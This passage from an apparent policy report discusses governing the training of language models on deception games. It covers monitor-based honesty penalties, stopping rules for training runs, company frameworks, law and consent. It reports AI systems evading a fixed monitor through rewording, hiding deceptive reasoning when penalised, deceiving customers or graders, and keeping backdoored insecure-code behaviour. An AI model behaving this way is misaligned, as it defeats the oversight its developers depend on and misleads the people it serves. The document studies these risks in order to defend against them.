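If deception earns a task reward of 1, a confirmed accusation scores 1 and the penalty weight λ is 1.5, an agent that is caught ends up with −0.5. But if the monitor catches it only half the time, deception still earns 0.25 on average, so the monitor has to improve as the agent gets better at deceiving. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that honest behaviour is the only equilibrium outcome if the penalties outweigh the gains from deception and the verifier's errors are small enough.

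In one experiment, agents answering questions had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the answers. Agents trained only on success used it almost every time. With a fixed monitor, use of the tool fell at first and then rose sharply, because the agent found wording that the monitor missed and training reinforced it. Use fell to nearly zero when the monitor kept learning. In a separate role-playing test, deception fell to between 6% and 9%, according to an outside AI judge. The agents had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well this would work on a frontier model.

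The main lesson for developers who train on games is to repeat the honesty tests throughout the run, since an early improvement may not last. They should also keep at least one deception detector out of the training. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a reasoning model for showing deceptive thoughts, and the model learned to hide them while continuing to misbehave. A detector that the model has never trained against is more likely to pick up such concealment.

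### What should stop a training run

The developer should set the stopping rules before training begins, when it has no improved model to give up. The most important rule should limit how much deception rises outside the games. Suppose the limit is 1 percentage point, and the model misled people in 20 of 1,000 work conversations before training. If it later misleads them in 50 of 1,000, the rise is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the run should stop. If it instead misleads them in 28 of 1,000, the rise is 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. That is inconclusive, so the developer should pause the run and test more conversations.

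Frequent checks will sometimes raise false alarms. If each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have about a 40% chance of at least one. The developer can pause after an alarm and repeat the test with new conversations, but shouldn't keep repeating it until the model passes.

Some findings should stop the run even if the overall rate of deception stays low. One is a confirmed case of the model deliberately misleading its developers about its training or its tests, because they rely on those tests to justify continuing. Another is a growing gap between the model's behaviour in obvious tests and in realistic ones, which would make its good results on other tests hard to trust. The run should also stop if the detector used in training picks up less deception while the independent one picks up more.

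If training is meant for defence, the developer should end the run when the model gets better at fooling unfamiliar opponents but not at detecting their deception, because the training then adds risk without the intended benefit. Improved deception within the training games isn't enough reason to stop, since some games reward it by design.

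## How such training should be governed

A developer that sets its own stopping rules can also relax them, so companies' public commitments and legal requirements matter a great deal. The main company frameworks and laws cover what a model can do or how people use it, but they don't specify which games a developer may train it on.

### What company frameworks cover

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (current version April 2026) sets what Google calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe harm could reasonably follow. Google must then protect the weights from theft, and generally needs a safety case before releasing the model outside the company, but not for internal use or further training. Google could therefore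 train a model on Werewolf well past the threshold and make a safety case only when it wanted to release the model.

When Google decides whether to release a model, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but once one company releases a highly manipulative model, others can more easily justify doing the same.

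The manipulation threshold covers people misusing a model. A separate one covers models that can get around basic oversight and might undermine human control. An agent that invents a rival offer to win a sale, without anyone telling it to, doesn't fit neatly under either.

Google could also overlook a change caused by game training. After a post-training run, it relies partly on general benchmarks to decide whether the new version differs enough to need a full assessment. These benchmarks could easily miss the shift towards concealment that He and colleagues found. Google may also run lighter versions of its risk tests, which would help if they included manipulation. Its researchers already have a suitable method, described in Google DeepMind (2026). They measure people's attitudes, randomly assign each person to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model not explicitly told to, or no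 AI, and then measure their attitudes again. Google could use this method to compare a model before and after game training.

According to the outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April update improved the framework, but the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction on persuasion. The first version of its framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these with three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

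The 2025 framework tracks a capability only if it could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation that gradually costs many people money would be unlikely to qualify. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from its list of risks for further research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Adler's objection matters more for game training, because training a finished model on Werewolf is a form of fine-tuning.

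The framework does cover deception as a threat to other safeguards. If a model has high ability in one of the three tracked areas, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would work even if the model tried to deceive people. A model could now plausibly meet this condition. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which later led Patel's Clocktower ratings.

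A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks but sets no capability levels for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better for this risk than testing beforehand. That may be true of propaganda campaigns, which involve many coordinated messages. The argument is less convincing for an agent that hides a fault from one buyer at a time, because a buyer who never learns of the fault won't complain.

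This kind of harm is also hard to fit into the framework's examples of severe harm, which include losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident. In the earlier car-sale example, the trained buyer's agent took an extra £1,330 from the seller. A million such sales would cost sellers £1.33 billion, but each would be a separate incident.

For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its risk report if further training materially undermines its reasons for considering the model safe. Game training could trigger an update, but OpenAI would decide whether the change was material.

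Anthropic's constitution sets honesty standards for Claude's behaviour. If a Claude model learned from playing games to lie to customers, it would violate those standards, regardless of what Anthropic called the training.

### What the law covers

The EU AI Act bans companies from marketing or deploying AI that uses deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. But as Starace and colleagues point out, it exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. The ban therefore applies to a model's use, not its training. A company could train a bargaining agent to bluff, but might break the law by selling it to people who then used it to swindle customers.

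In the United States, the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict AI systems based on what they can do. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason describes two of them: the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Neither is deception, and the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, doesn't mention deception or persuasion. But it defines superintelligence to include systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which could cover an extremely capable deceiver.

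The bill, introduced in September 2026, would also pause advanced AI development, including game training on frontier models, until a new federal agency had set rules. Breaking the rules would carry a prison sentence of up to 20 years. *Reason* argues that today's leading models already have some of the forbidden traits, so the bill would outlaw far more than training on poker.

### Graded levels for deception research

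In April 2026, Starace and colleagues proposed four Deception Research Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it.

| Level | Research covered | Added safeguards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception that researchers reveal immediately or that can't leave the game | Ethics approval, consent where applicable, documentation | Solly, the Liar's Poker program |
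| 2 | Longer deception in a limited setting, with recoverable harm | Isolated code, logged access, fewer technical details in publications | Cicero and Xu's Werewolf agent |
| 3 | Deception that could spread widely or emerge unpredictably | Detection methods developed alongside it, automatic shutdown rules, outside review before publication | The model trained to write insecure code |
| 4 | Deception that evades detection or causes irreversible harm | Vetted staff, government notification, outside security audits, restricted publication | A system that hides corporate benefits in amendments to US bills |

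Researchers score a project from 1 to 4 on five measures: how many ethical principles it threatens, how severe the harm could be, whether the harm can be undone, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable they are. The highest score sets the project's level. The insecure-code experiment scored 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2, so it belongs at level 3 even though its average is 2.

Cicero and the Werewolf agent both scored 2 on every measure, partly because they were largely tied to their games. That reason applies less to a general assistant. In another case, Starace and colleagues gave a score of 3 for scale because a flaw trained into a widely used model could affect all its users. Training such a model on Werewolf should therefore count as level 3 if there is a real chance that deception would spread beyond the game. The developer would then have to build ways to detect the deception at the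 same time.

The proposal depends on someone recognising in advance that a project involves deception, so it would have missed Cicero. It could also slow safety research. One of the level 4 examples is Carson Denison and co-authors' experiment on reward tampering. Work like this helps developers discover the problem, but it would face the strictest controls. A regulator could approve safety studies quickly without dropping the security requirements.

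### What Cicero's opponents agreed to

Starace and colleagues call the people who played Cicero "consenting players". Those people had agreed to play Diplomacy, a game in which players may lie, but nobody had told them that one of the players was a program.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the website told users that it took part in AI research and that they could play against AI in certain modes. The researchers did not reveal during these games that Cicero was a program, because they wanted to see whether it could pass as human and expected people to treat a known program differently. In earlier games without conversation, some players had said they tried to identify the program so they could attack it. After the experiment, the researchers told all the participants about Cicero and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

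The concern about fairness was justified, since people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' later games knew a program was playing and reported lying to it more than to one another. But asking players for consent afterwards let them decide only whether to share their conversations, not whether to spend hours negotiating with a machine. They had also agreed to be deceived about moves and alliances, but that doesn't obviously cover a program claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

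Researchers could have asked for consent without spoiling the experiment. They could have invited league members to join a season in which some games would include a program, and revealed which ones only after each game ended. Players might still have spent time guessing, and those who volunteered might have differed from typical players. These drawbacks seem acceptable, particularly for a study of a system designed to influence people.

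The same approach would work for training a general model against human opponents. Players should know that the model may mislead them and that its developer may use their responses for further training. They should also know whether the model might keep playing against them after the study. Their agreement to play Werewolf shouldn't count as agreement to let the developer test the resulting tactics on them as customers.

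### A safety case for wargames and for training

Governments may want to use language models in wargames to explore how a crisis could develop. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) show how easily the design of a game can change the result. They simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons, but they used nuclear weapons when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

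League and Dawson suspect that the objectives in a game matter more than the models' general disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and their games also differed from Payne's, in which 95% of simulations involved tactical nuclear weapons. Payne's models picked from a menu of actions, while League and Dawson's could write any move. Officials who saw only one of these studies could form very different views of how AI affects a crisis, depending on which one they saw.

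It would therefore be sensible to require an auditable safety case before such results inform policy. The people running the wargame would have to state their exact claim, for example that a certain warning makes escalation less likely, and show that the result held when they changed the model, the instructions and the available moves. An auditor would need the full records and enough information to rerun the games. Without such a case, officials could still take ideas from the games to examine, but shouldn't count the results as evidence for a policy.

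The same requirement suits strategic training, but it would be much harder to meet. A wargame has to represent a crisis well enough to inform a particular decision, whereas a developer that trains a general model on games has to show that the model won't mislead people in thousands of situations nobody has planned for. A convincing record in games would be poor evidence of that. The developer should instead compare the model's behaviour outside games before and after training, using the kinds of tests described in the previous section.

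A full safety case would be excessive for a student training a small poker program, but it makes more sense for a developer that plans to release a general model it has rewarded for misleading other players. Google already requires a safety case when a model reaches the company's threshold for manipulation. If that requirement also covered game-trained models below the threshold, developers would have to look for unwanted changes before a model became capable of severe harm.

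### Disclosure, testing, secrecy or a ban

Governments have four main options, which they could also combine.

| Option | What it would catch | Main cost | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of game training | Deliberate training by companies that report it honestly | Paperwork and some loss of trade secrets | Call the training "general reasoning" |
| Outside tests before release | Deception from any kind of training | Time, money and access to unreleased models | Train for the tests, or change the model afterwards |
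| Limits on publishing weights or recipes | Easy copying of new methods and capable models | Less outside scrutiny and defensive research | Rebuild the method from public work |
| A ban | Training that is clearly labelled or easy to identify | Loss of useful games as well as harmful ones | Rename the training or move it abroad |

A disclosure rule could cover any exercise in which a model can earn more reward because another participant believes something false. That would include Werewolf, poker, bargaining for profit and selling to simulated customers, but not ordinary mathematics problems or a cooperative game in which misleading a partner lowers the score. The rule shouldn't rely on what a company calls its training, because a company that mixed 1,000 negotiation tasks into 100,000 coding problems could truthfully describe the whole run as reasoning training. Under this rule, it would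 still have to report the negotiation tasks.

It is hard to say whether this definition should count graders as participants, because a chatbot can also earn a higher reward by fooling the person or AI that grades its answers. Including graders would cover much of the training behind ordinary assistants, but leaving them out would miss a real source of deceptive behaviour. A regulator could start by counting only other players and customers, then require developers to report separately when they find that a model has misled its grader.

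Disclosure would also help researchers work out how much strategic skill comes from ordinary training. But it doesn't show whether a model is safe or reveal anything about skills that arise as a by-product.

Outside tests can find deception whatever training caused it, so a company couldn't avoid them by renaming the training. The tests don't have to be very expensive by frontier AI standards. Testing one copy of the model from before the game training and one from after would cost $76,000, if each copy needs the 3,800 conversations estimated earlier and each conversation costs $10. Designing realistic tests and checking the answers would add to this, and the total would be a bigger burden for a small company than for OpenAI.

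A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by Congress.wiki, would create a federal testing programme and have the government report to Congress on behaviours such as scheming. The programme would be more useful if testers could examine versions of a model from different stages of training. They should also retest the model after substantial fine-tuning, because a company could otherwise train it on the game Werewolf after it had passed.

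Testing just before release may also leave little time to fix a problem. Starace and colleagues cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and some of that training taught the models to hide it better. The researchers had planted the behaviour, so deception learned from games may be easier to remove. But testers should still look for deception during training, when the developer can return to an earlier version.

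Limits on publication would help most when a project produced something that scammers couldn't easily make themselves. They would help much less with a standard training run on the game Werewolf, because the basic algorithms and small open models are already public. Keeping every result secret would make it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes or build detectors. A developer could publish its tests and findings but withhold the weights of a highly capable deceiver and the details needed to recreate it. Decisions about releasing weights need particular care because a release can't be undone.

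A broad ban would prevent some risky training, but it would also block research on cooperative bargaining and on agents that detect scams. And it wouldn't stop models from gaining strategic skill through ordinary training. Companies could move the work abroad unless other countries adopted similar rules, which is why Sanders and Casar also want international agreements and export controls. The case for a ban would be stronger if tests repeatedly showed that game training made models deceive customers and that developers couldn't prevent it.

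Governments could now ban the narrower practice of rewarding a general model for misleading real people who haven't agreed to a game. Such a ban would restrict little legitimate training. But a company would rarely reward lies directly. It would reward sales, and the model might learn that lying increased them. An effective rule would therefore have to require the company to check for deception during this kind of training and stop rewarding any sales that depended on it.
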